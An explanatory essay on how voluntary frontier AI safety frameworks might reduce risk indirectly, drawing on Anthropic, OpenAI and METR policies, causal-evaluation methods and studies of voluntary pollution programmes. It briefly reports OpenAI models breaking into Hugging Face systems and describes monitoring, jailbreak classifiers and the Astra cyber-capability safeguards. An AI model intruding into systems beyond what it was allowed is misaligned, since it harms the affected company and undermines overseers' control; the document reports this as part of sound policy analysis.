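# Indirect routes by which voluntary AI safety frameworks might lower risk

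## What voluntary safety frameworks are and how they might act indirectly

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, test for and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began publishing these policies in 2023, when no law required them to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on advanced cyberattacks, and on models that can act with a high degree of autonomy. A minority also cover other harms, such as child sexual exploitation.

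A voluntary safety framework could lower risk directly if the company that wrote it follows it. It could also lower risk indirectly, through its effects on other people. Staff who have to test models may get better at testing, and officials who read the results may learn what the models can do. Rival companies may feel pressure to publish something similar, and lawmakers may use the framework's text as a basis for legislation.

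### The parts of a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes grading these documents from A to F, divides a typical framework into risk identification, assessment, mitigation and governance. The company first describes how a model could lead to catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon (identification). It then explains which tests would reveal the relevant abilities and how it will interpret the results (assessment), what it will do if the results are bad (mitigation), and who checks that all this happens (governance). The industry's own outline, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, has five parts because it lists thresholds separately.

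A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, which the company names in advance, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that directly blocks harm, such as a filter on dangerous requests or protection against theft of the model. Many thresholds depend on how much more people could do with the model than without it. OpenAI places a model at its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The fixed year matters because a company that compared each new model with its immediate predecessor might find a small improvement every time and never conclude that a model had reached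 the threshold.

No outside standard fixes how much risk is acceptable, so each developer decides for itself, and the frameworks differ a good deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of them. All twelve contain safeguards for released models and some arrangement for accountability. All but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have capability thresholds. Eight name conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Only seven state that the company intends to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This is a serious gap in the other five, because a test that doesn't draw out those abilities can place a dangerous model below the threshold.

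### An example: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

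OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had judged its earlier models to be at High. On 7 August 2026, it announced that after testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, it could no longer rule out Critical.

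That doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). It set up automatic monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. After more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These included training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would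 also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

The sequence from threshold to test to safeguard is unusually clear here, but the framework was not OpenAI's only reason to act. Other OpenAI models had recently broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the Astra finding as reasons for a broad tightening of security, which included a two-week pause in one kind of training. Some of this would presumably have happened without a framework, since OpenAI suspended certain uses of its models in its research clusters immediately after the incident. The threshold's effect is clearer in one measure. Once OpenAI had decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring rule, which had covered only training and evaluation, to every use of Astra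 with tools.

### From voluntary policies to legal requirements

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, made the general case for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

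By then the voluntary documents also had legal counterparts. California's SB 53 is a transparency law, which means it requires developers to publish and follow their own safety framework but does not set the level of safety the framework must reach. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also call for frameworks. In response, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and uses it for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A developer's voluntary policy therefore now overlaps with a document it is required to write.

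### Direct effects and indirect routes

A framework's direct effect is the reduction in risk from the safeguards it makes its own company apply. An indirect route is one where the framework lowers risk by changing what people know, expect or require.

One company's filter and the team that tested for it show where the line runs. Under its early policy, Anthropic had to meet a standard called ASL-3 once a model might help people of modest skill and means to make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, as Anthropic (2026) recounts, it developed classifiers, which are filters that screen both the requests users send and the answers the model gives. Any attack that those filters prevent counts as a direct effect, because the framework demanded the filters. Now suppose that the team which ran the tests stays on and, a year later, notices a danger that no threshold covers. The framework never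 asked for that discovery. It helped to create people who could make it, so the benefit is indirect. (Nor can one take for granted that such a team stays: the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

The reduction in risk from a filter can also be both a direct and an indirect effect of voluntary frameworks. If a second company installs a filter because Anthropic's example made it look normal, and its own framework also requires the filter, the reduction is an indirect effect of Anthropic's framework and a direct effect of the second company's. Adding the two effects together would count the same reduction twice.

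The distinction also limits what can be concluded from a framework's grade. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* defines effectiveness as the degree to which a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company adhered to it, and it instructs graders to look for clear causal pathways from the framework's thresholds, tests and safeguards to that result. This criterion covers only direct effects. A framework could score badly because its safeguards are weak and still give a legislature the outline of a law. It is also possible for a very strict framework to score well without changing anything outside the company.

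Anthropic's own policy now relies more on indirect routes. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table in the current policy puts the two side by side. For AI systems that can automate the work of large research teams, the industry column lists a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not misuse or steal the model. In the company column, Anthropic promises less: ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of the model's behaviour, and published reports on risk.

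Anthropic says it cannot commit to the measures in the industry column on its own. It makes some conditional promises, such as meeting that standard if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise, where the industry column goes further than the company column, the text can lower risk only if it leads others to act. Anthropic says it will try to encourage this through example, technical work and advocacy.

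### What the proponents hoped for

A theory of change explains how an action is supposed to lead to its intended result. The two fullest ones for safety frameworks date from February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework. One is Anthropic's own, and the other is by Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic. The two accounts are therefore not independent, and both describe what people had hoped for at the start, more than two years earlier.

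Karnofsky names three goals:

1. **A forcing function for safeguards.** A company that has publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain protections should work hard to have them ready. The promise need not be unbreakable for this to work. The embarrassment of missing its own standard is supposed to be motive enough.
2. **A testbed for regulation.** Regulators can more easily require a practice that large developers already follow, or at least agree is important. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would be a floor for the law if the political will to act was strong. If it was weak, they might be the best available.
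3. **Consensus and common knowledge about risk.** Developers already had an interest in testing for dangerous abilities. Frameworks would tie the results to particular ways of causing harm, so that more people would know whether models were becoming dangerous and what might be done about it.

Karnofsky says a long voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. A reader in 2023 could easily have thought it was, because METR listed readiness to pause as part of a good policy and argued that development should be expected to halt where accurate tests found dangerous capabilities.

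Anthropic describes four mechanisms. The first is an internal forcing function, close to Karnofsky's. Safeguards would become a condition of launching or training a model, which would make their importance clear to a large and growing staff. The second is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's announcement would encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and these might become industry standards or inform legislation. The third is "creating more consensus about risks". On reaching a threshold, Anthropic would apply its own safeguards and then use its test results to argue that other companies and governments should act too. The fourth, "looking to the future", concerns protections too demanding for any single company, such as making models robust against misuse by states. Anthropic hoped that by the time models needed these protections, the world would see the danger clearly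 and governments would help put them in place.

These aims do not line up one to one with the four indirect routes.

| Indirect route | Karnofsky's goals | Anthropic's mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Building a company's capacity to test models | Forcing function, as a by-product | Internal forcing function, as a by-product |
| Informing governments | Consensus and common knowledge | Consensus about risks; looking to the future |
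| Setting industry norms | Testbed, where several developers share a practice | Race to the top |
| Giving lawmakers a text to copy | Testbed | Race to the top, in its later stage |

The forcing function is mainly a claim about direct effect. It is in the table only because a company that must know whether it has crossed a threshold needs people and methods to find out. "Looking to the future" is more a hoped-for result of the other routes than a separate route, since governments would first have to learn of the danger and then decide to act on it.

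METR wrote its 2023 text before anyone knew how things would turn out, so it offers a partial check on these recollections. The text includes the testbed idea, under that name, and the idea that a framework would help a developer decide which protections to work on first. METR expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and the policies would improve. This is a version of the norms route. METR also expected the people who had carried out the policies to become valuable to future regulators, who could hire them. On this view, testing capacity would serve the public even after it had left the company that built it.

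That document gives much less support for the aim of informing governments. METR's summary of the benefits doesn't list building consensus about risk. The closest thing is an emergency provision, under which a developer that continues because its rivals' progress seems too dangerous should plainly tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work is no longer safe. Karnofsky and Anthropic may well have had the wider aim in 2023, but the evidence for it here comes from their later statements.

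## How an indirect effect could be shown

The statement that safety frameworks lower risk indirectly contains several claims, and evidence for one of them can look like evidence for all. A legislator might copy a passage from a company's framework into a bill, and the bill might become law. That would show where the words came from. It wouldn't show that the legislature would have done nothing without the framework, or that the law makes anyone safer. Four questions keep these matters apart:

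1. Did the intermediate change happen? Depending on the route, it could be a more skilled testing team, a better-informed government, a new practice at rival companies or a new law.
2. Did frameworks cause it? The comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the frameworks had not existed.
3. Does the change lower risk? A law that companies ignore, or a testing team whose warnings nobody heeds, may leave risk where it was.
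4. Does the gain exceed any harm done on the way? Frameworks might, for example, help a mild law to pass where a legislature would otherwise have passed a strict one.

Even deciding whether the change happened takes some care, because someone has to choose what to measure. Environmental leadership programmes are voluntary schemes that aim partly to change business culture, in the hope that a cleaner environment will follow. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2011) count choosing suitable measures for such social goals among the core difficulties of evaluating these programmes. The same choice affects any claim about norms in AI. The norm appears to have spread much further if it is measured by the publication of frameworks than if it is measured by a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities, which only seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had.

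It is harder to observe whether a change lowers risk, because the harms that frameworks address are rare or have never happened. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a testing team prevented. An investigator has to measure something observable instead, such as how often the team detects a dangerous ability that colleagues have hidden in a model, and then argue that success on this test is relevant to the real danger.

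### Why comparing before and after is not enough

Suppose that AI companies tested their models far more thoroughly in 2026 than in 2022. Frameworks appeared between those years, but the models also became much more capable, the companies grew, and governments began to ask about dangerous abilities. Any of these changes could have led to more testing. The usual way to separate such causes is to compare how testing changed across many companies, some with a framework and some without.

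AI has too few companies for this to work well. Twelve frameworks make a small sample, and the companies behind them read one another's policies and hire one another's staff, so they aren't twelve independent cases. Sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments in the same month. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, their study of the chemical industry, that almost all firms in concentrated industries tend to adopt a self-regulation programme at about the same time. That leaves hardly any firms to compare them with.

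Companies also decide whether to adopt a framework, which creates a selection problem when adopters are compared with other companies. If the most careful companies adopt first, they will look safer than the rest even if the framework changed nothing. But a company with a poor record might adopt a framework to improve its reputation, and a framework that did some good would then appear useless or harmful. Without knowing why each company adopted one, an investigator can't tell whether the comparison overstates or understates the framework's effect.

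Some causes also act on every company. A government that threatens regulation may push companies to publish frameworks and, separately, to test more. Publication and testing would then rise together even if neither affected the other. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) describes a similar difficulty with pollution. Firms may join a voluntary scheme to forestall mandatory rules, but the threat of those rules also applies to firms that stay out. Participants might improve sooner, and the gap would then fade as the other firms responded to the same threat. An investigator who compared the groups after that would find no difference, whether or not the scheme had helped.

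### Process tracing

Process tracing works around the shortage of companies by studying one case closely. The investigator takes an event, such as the passage of a law or a company's decision to adopt a threshold, and looks for the traces that each possible explanation would have left. These might be drafts, dated emails, meeting minutes or participants' recollections. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, set out a framework for using and teaching the method, partly because scholars often invoked it without applying it rigorously. The framework centres on four tests, which differ in how much an investigator learns from finding a trace and from failing to find it.

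A trace is informative to the extent that it is likelier under one explanation than under its rivals. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds after finding the trace = odds before × (chance of the trace if the claim is true ÷ chance of the trace if it is false)

The table shows the rule's results for an investigator who initially thinks a claim is 50% likely. The chances in the second and third columns are invented to show the typical pattern of each test.

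| Test | Chance of the trace if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the trace turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes a claim only slightly more or less likely. For example, a company's testing team might double in the year after it publishes a framework. This fits the claim that the framework increased testing capacity, but a fast-growing company might have doubled every team anyway.

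A hoop test is a test that a claim must pass if it is true. Take the claim that a company adopted a capability threshold because a rival had published one. For this to be true, the company must have known about the rival's threshold when it made the decision. If its records show that the board approved the threshold months before the rival's policy existed, the claim is almost certainly wrong. If the dates fit, the claim remains possible, but so do many others, because anything that happened after the rival's announcement would pass the same test.

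A smoking gun is evidence that strongly supports an explanation if found but does little to weaken it if missing. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, illustrates the term with a murder suspect found with a recently fired gun. An equivalent in AI might be a private memo in which a minister asks for money to build a government testing unit and cites one company's published test results as the reason. Few rival explanations would account for such a memo, but its absence would mean little because ministers don't write down every reason they have. The legislative finding in California's SB 53 that refers to developers' voluntary frameworks is a possible smoking gun for another route, in which frameworks give lawmakers a text to copy.

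Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Suppose a legislature required its drafters to record the source of every clause in a bill. An entry naming a company's framework would establish where that clause came from, and a complete record with no such entry would refute the claim that the bill borrowed from a framework. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have evidence of this kind. Even this record would settle only the origin of the wording. The legislature might have passed a similar law in different words, so the investigator would still need evidence about what the drafters would have done if no framework had existed.

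The strength of a test depends on how far the investigator can trust the trace. Mahoney, a political scientist, points out that a hoop or smoking-gun test becomes a straw in the wind when there is enough doubt about the trace. An AI company, for example, has reason to describe its framework as influential whether or not it was, so its statement is nearly as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A rival's admission that it had copied the framework would be stronger evidence, since the rival gains little by saying so.

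### Contribution analysis

Many of the changes at issue have several causes, so it may not make sense to ask which one was responsible. Contribution analysis is a method for such cases. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, sets out six steps: state the attribution problem, write down a theory of change and the risks to it, gather existing evidence, assemble a "contribution story" and the challenges to it, look for more evidence where the story is weak, and revise it.

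In the case of AI, an evaluator might ask whether companies' test results led a government to tighten its rules on ordering synthetic DNA. The theory of change would be that a threshold in a framework leads to a test, the test leads to a report, and an official reads the report and makes a new rule. Any link could fail. The company might have tested for its own commercial reasons, or the official might never have opened the report. Mayne also asks evaluators to identify other factors that could have influenced the outcome and to judge how much they mattered. Here they would include the government's own tests, warnings from biologists and perhaps an incident in the news. If the official had already drafted the rule when the report arrived, the evaluator would have to narrow the contribution story to something like "the report helped to get the rule approved", and then look for evidence about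 the approval.

Process tracing can supply the evidence for individual links, and *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) combines the two methods. White and Phillips (2012) reviewed evaluation methods for cases with few subjects and found that several share a core approach, in which the evaluator specifies a theory of change and rival explanations, then collects evidence that could support or refute each one. They think this approach can establish causation beyond reasonable doubt if evaluators apply it properly, but that evaluators need to do more to reduce bias in gathering and reporting qualitative evidence. In AI there are few witnesses, and many of them have worked for the companies, advised the governments or helped to design the policies under study.

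The word "contributed" is a weak point because a framework could contribute to a law that would have passed anyway. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges uncertainty about what kinds of claim the method can support. A contribution supports the claim that frameworks lower risk only if the outcome would have been worse, later or less likely without it.

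### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

Where there are enough companies, researchers can compare those that join a voluntary programme with those that don't. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (non-participants after − non-participants before)

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession. It doesn't by itself remove the selection problem, so researchers may also match each participant with a non-participant that looked equally likely to join, given its size, industry and other traits. They may also use an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the result.

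The method has a serious weakness when the effect of interest is indirect. It uses non-participants to estimate what would have happened without the programme, but the norms route is supposed to change non-participants too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every AI company would have cut its risk by 10% without frameworks. Frameworks raise the cut to 20% among adopters and, through their example, to 15% among other companies. Comparing the two groups then gives an effect of 5 percentage points, although the true effect is 10 points for adopters and 5 for the rest. If frameworks raised the cut equally in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero.

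Griffiths and colleagues found something of this sort in Ohio. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to join the voluntary Tox-Minus Initiative. Plants that joined chose their own five-year goals and reported on their progress. Forty-four of the invited plants took part, along with nine others that reported to the national register of toxic emissions. Griffiths and colleagues compared emissions before and after the programme, using matched plants and separating the effect of an invitation from the effect of joining. An invitation led to a significant fall in air emissions whether or not the plant joined. Participants cut emissions subject to the Clean Air Act by more than non-participants, but a study that measured only the effect of joining would have missed the effect of the invitation.

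The finding needs some caution, because the agency invited the largest polluters, which may also have had the most room to improve. It still suggests a way to look for indirect effects in AI. An investigator could compare companies by the date they first came under pressure to adopt a framework, as well as by the date they published one. A company that never published a framework might still have changed its testing after a government asked it to adopt one.

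### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care may be the most useful precedent for safety frameworks. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but let each company decide how far to reduce its pollution. Members assessed their own progress, with no outside verification required, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

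King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the national register to which US plants above a certain size must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and compared each plant's actual emissions with that estimate. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly relative to their industries than non-members did, by 0.045 units a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8.

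That estimate doesn't correct for unobserved differences between members and non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This model depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it provides little evidence about the rest. Neither model gave any sign that membership helped.

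King and Lenox also looked at whether firms cut their emissions faster after 1990 than before. The yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. (The gap is smaller in the estimates for individual facilities, at roughly 13 points against 6.) This could mean, as King and Lenox suggest, that Responsible Care did more for non-members than for members, perhaps because it drew public attention to the companies outside it.

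If Responsible Care caused non-members to speed up, the programme had a large indirect effect and almost no direct one. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and at about the same time Congress amended the Clean Air Act (1990) and the federal government began a voluntary programme on toxic chemicals (1991). King and Lenox established that non-members sped up. To show that Responsible Care was the reason, someone would have to trace how the pressure reached them, for example by finding customers who had started asking non-members why they hadn't joined.

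In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) returned to Responsible Care with a stronger correction for selection, using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. Their draft explains one of the instruments with an example. If Dow Chemical comes under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, and membership then covers its plant in Louisiana too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there can be attributed to membership. This assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner techniques from one plant to the other.

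On this evidence, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. The size of the estimate depends on the specification. The draft used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, and it found no average effect in most specifications and an increase of 7 to 9% in several. Both versions of the paper found no average improvement from membership and attribute this to the programme's lack of outside certification or penalties.

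Safety frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care programme in that companies set their own standards and largely judge their own compliance. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that a published framework has a direct effect. It is less informative about indirect effects, because members are compared with plants outside the programme, and any benefit to those plants would make members look worse.

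King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees credited with greatly reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. The institute covered few companies, and frontier AI also has few. But regulation had softened competition between the nuclear companies, which it has hardly done for AI developers, and a government regulator backed the institute and could punish companies. A transparency law that obliges companies to follow their own frameworks brings AI somewhat closer to the nuclear arrangement. If compliance improves after such a law, an evaluator should not credit the voluntary policy with the effect of the legal duty.

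### The 33/50 programme

The voluntary programme of 1991 was the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s 33/50, named for its goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency asked companies to commit to reductions and offered publicity and technical information in return. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out. According to the EPA's *33/50 Program* (1999), releases had halved by 1994, a year early. From 1988 to 1995, participating companies cut their releases by 64% and non-participants by 40%.

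The agency's figures also illustrate self-selection. Between 1988 and 1990, before the programme began in 1991, the companies that would later join cut their releases by about 20%, while those that never joined cut theirs by about 7%. Between 1990 and 1995, the participants cut their releases by 55% and the others by 36%. Some of that gap may be due to the programme, and some may be the earlier trend continuing. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was also forcing companies to phase out the ozone-depleting chemicals on the list.

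Researchers who tried to separate these causes reached different answers. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and corrected for the fact that participants had chosen to join. They concluded that participation significantly reduced firms' toxic releases between 1991 and 1993.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, found no significant effect between 1991 and 1995. They compared facilities that had made their own commitment with others owned by the same group of participating firms. Their sample had 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 publicly traded firms, and only 126 of the facilities had committed. A firm received the publicity if even one of its facilities took part, so an individual facility had little to gain from joining. The comparison therefore tests whether a facility's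 commitment matters when no reward comes with it. It could easily miss a company-wide effect, because a promise by head office might lead all of the company's facilities to improve.

The choice of sample also affects the result. Among the publicly traded firms that Vidovic and Khanna used, participants cut their releases by 42.4% and non-participants by 43.6%. In the agency's full data, which included private firms, the figures were 41.8% and 30.4%. These figures are not corrected for selection, but they show how a programme can look ineffective in one set of companies and effective in another. Bi and Khanna (2012) used facility-level data in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect was weaker when they counted every facility as a participant if its parent firm had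 joined.

An AI company is similarly mixed. Its framework may change how one team tests for biological dangers without influencing its cybersecurity staff or the division that sells a smaller model. An evaluator who gives each company a single mark for having a framework could miss a real effect by averaging it with parts of the company where nothing changed. Studying teams, models and dangers separately would also increase the number of observations, though not the number of independent companies.

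Positive results are not typical in the wider literature. Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found that participants performed worse than non-participants, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). Darnall suggested that some companies outside the programmes may have set themselves stronger goals. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a chapter published by the National Academies, argues that poor data and self-selection have tended to make such programmes look better than they are. Both problems are worse in AI, where developers produce most of the data on their own models.

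### Mandatory disclosure

All of these studies use emissions data that companies had to report by law, under a policy separate from the voluntary programmes. That policy, the Toxics Release Inventory, has required reports since 1987 from companies in and out of the programmes. It may itself have lowered pollution, since neighbours, investors and journalists could see who was emitting what. Total releases of a consistent list of chemicals fell from 4.02 billion pounds in 1988 to 3.43 billion in 1990, a drop of almost 15%, according to the agency's figures.

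That figure has no comparison group. Every plant above the size limit had to report, so no similar plants were exempt, and nobody had counted emissions before the reports began. Researchers have instead compared how different plants responded. In a paper on how firms respond to disclosure, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel review evidence that the pressure on a polluter varies with local conditions such as voting rates and environmental activism. If disclosure works through such pressure, plants should improve more where people are more likely to read the reports and complain.

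An AI transparency law raises the same difficulty because it applies to every large developer at once, and the same approach could help. If published frameworks and test results lower risk by informing outsiders, companies with demanding business customers or attentive regulators should change more than companies without them. But AI has no equivalent of pounds of toxic chemicals, a quantity that everyone must report in the same units. Developers choose many of their own tests, and a rise in reported dangers could mean that models have become more dangerous or that testers have improved.

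### An invented example with two laws

Suppose an investigator has somehow answered the questions about cause and risk for one legislature. The legislature can pass a transparency law, pass a strict law that sets a required level of safety, or pass neither. The transparency law would cut risk by 5% and the strict law by 30% (both numbers are invented).

| | With frameworks | Without frameworks |
|---|---|---|
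| Probability of a transparency law | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Probability of a strict law | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Expected cut from the transparency law | 0.60 × 5% = 3.00% | 0.45 × 5% = 2.25% |
| Expected cut from the strict law | 0.07 × 30% = 2.10% | 0.10 × 30% = 3.00% |
| Total expected cut in risk | 5.10% | 5.25% |

Frameworks raise the legislature's probability of passing some law from 0.55 to 0.67, but they still increase expected risk by 0.15 percentage points.

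The same calculation can be done for 100 such legislatures, assuming that frameworks never prevent a transparency law that would otherwise have passed. In 45 of them, the transparency law passes with or without frameworks. In 12, frameworks lead to a transparency law where there would have been no law, a gain of 5 points each, or 60 in all. In 3, they lead to a transparency law where there would have been a strict law, a loss of 25 points each, or 75 in all. The other 40 are unaffected. The net loss is 15 points, which is again 0.15 per legislature.

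In any one of the 60 legislatures with a transparency law, the chance that frameworks changed the outcome is at most one in four. If they did, there is a one-in-five chance that they displaced a stricter law. Drafts and interviews might show what happened, but the text of the law would not, because it could be identical in all 60.

Small differences in these numbers determine whether frameworks raise or lower risk overall. If frameworks lowered the probability of the strict law from 0.10 to 0.08 instead of 0.07, the expected cut in risk with frameworks would be 5.4%, larger than without them. At 0.075, the expected cuts with and without frameworks would be equal. They would also be equal if the strict law cut risk by 25% instead of 30%, or if the transparency law cut it by 6% instead of 5%. No one can estimate the chance of a law that never passed to within half a percentage point. In this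 example, the strict law never had more than a one-in-ten chance, so the argument that voluntary policies displace stricter law is difficult to dismiss just because strict laws were unlikely.

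## Building the capacity to test models inside companies

The first organisation a framework could change is the company that wrote it. The framework requires tests for named dangers, so the company hires people who can run them and builds the tools they need. The results reach whoever decides on training and release, and some of those decisions change. Each step can fail. For example, a company might test diligently but file the results away, or its leaders might read them and change nothing.

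The indirect benefit here is the ability to measure a danger, which is separate from the safeguards against it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's move to its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, but it provides much more evidence about safeguards than about measurement.

### Anthropic's move to ASL-3

Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. The company had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

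According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold for ASL-3 protections. But the model had improved on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real work of making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold soon. It therefore decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them, so that it would have time to find faults in the protections.

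The next model, Claude Opus 4, clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from anything they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, so it activated the standard as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller improvement on its predecessor, did not come near the threshold.

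The results for Opus 4 therefore confirmed a plan Anthropic had already made. The earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had helped to change a decision, along with an expectation of rapid progress that Anthropic could have formed without a testing team. The tests may have made the clearest difference for Sonnet 4, because they gave Anthropic a reason not to extend the new protections to that model.

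The testers also did not settle how dangerous the models were. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, which made them less persuasive to outsiders, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. By then the framework had produced strong safeguards, but its measurement of the danger they addressed was much less certain.

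### What Karnofsky says the policy caused

Most of the evidence about what happened inside the company comes from Karnofsky, who began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after it took effect, joined full time in January 2025 and worked on the ASL-3 safeguards report. Karnofsky was well placed to see what the policy did, but also had reasons to conclude that it achieved something, having helped come up with the idea and later taken a job working on it. Karnofsky also had a reason to criticize the old version, having pushed since February 2025 to replace it, so neither the praise nor the criticism is plainly an admission against interest.

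Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (requests worded so that a model ignores its restrictions) on the most dangerous topics better than they would have without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that screen requests and answers largely because of pressure from the policy.

The research was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems, keep them running as those systems changed, and hold down the cost. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners offering the models on their own platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, the policy helped by making robustness to jailbreaks a declared company goal. The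 Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, met regularly with staff from many departments to coordinate the work.

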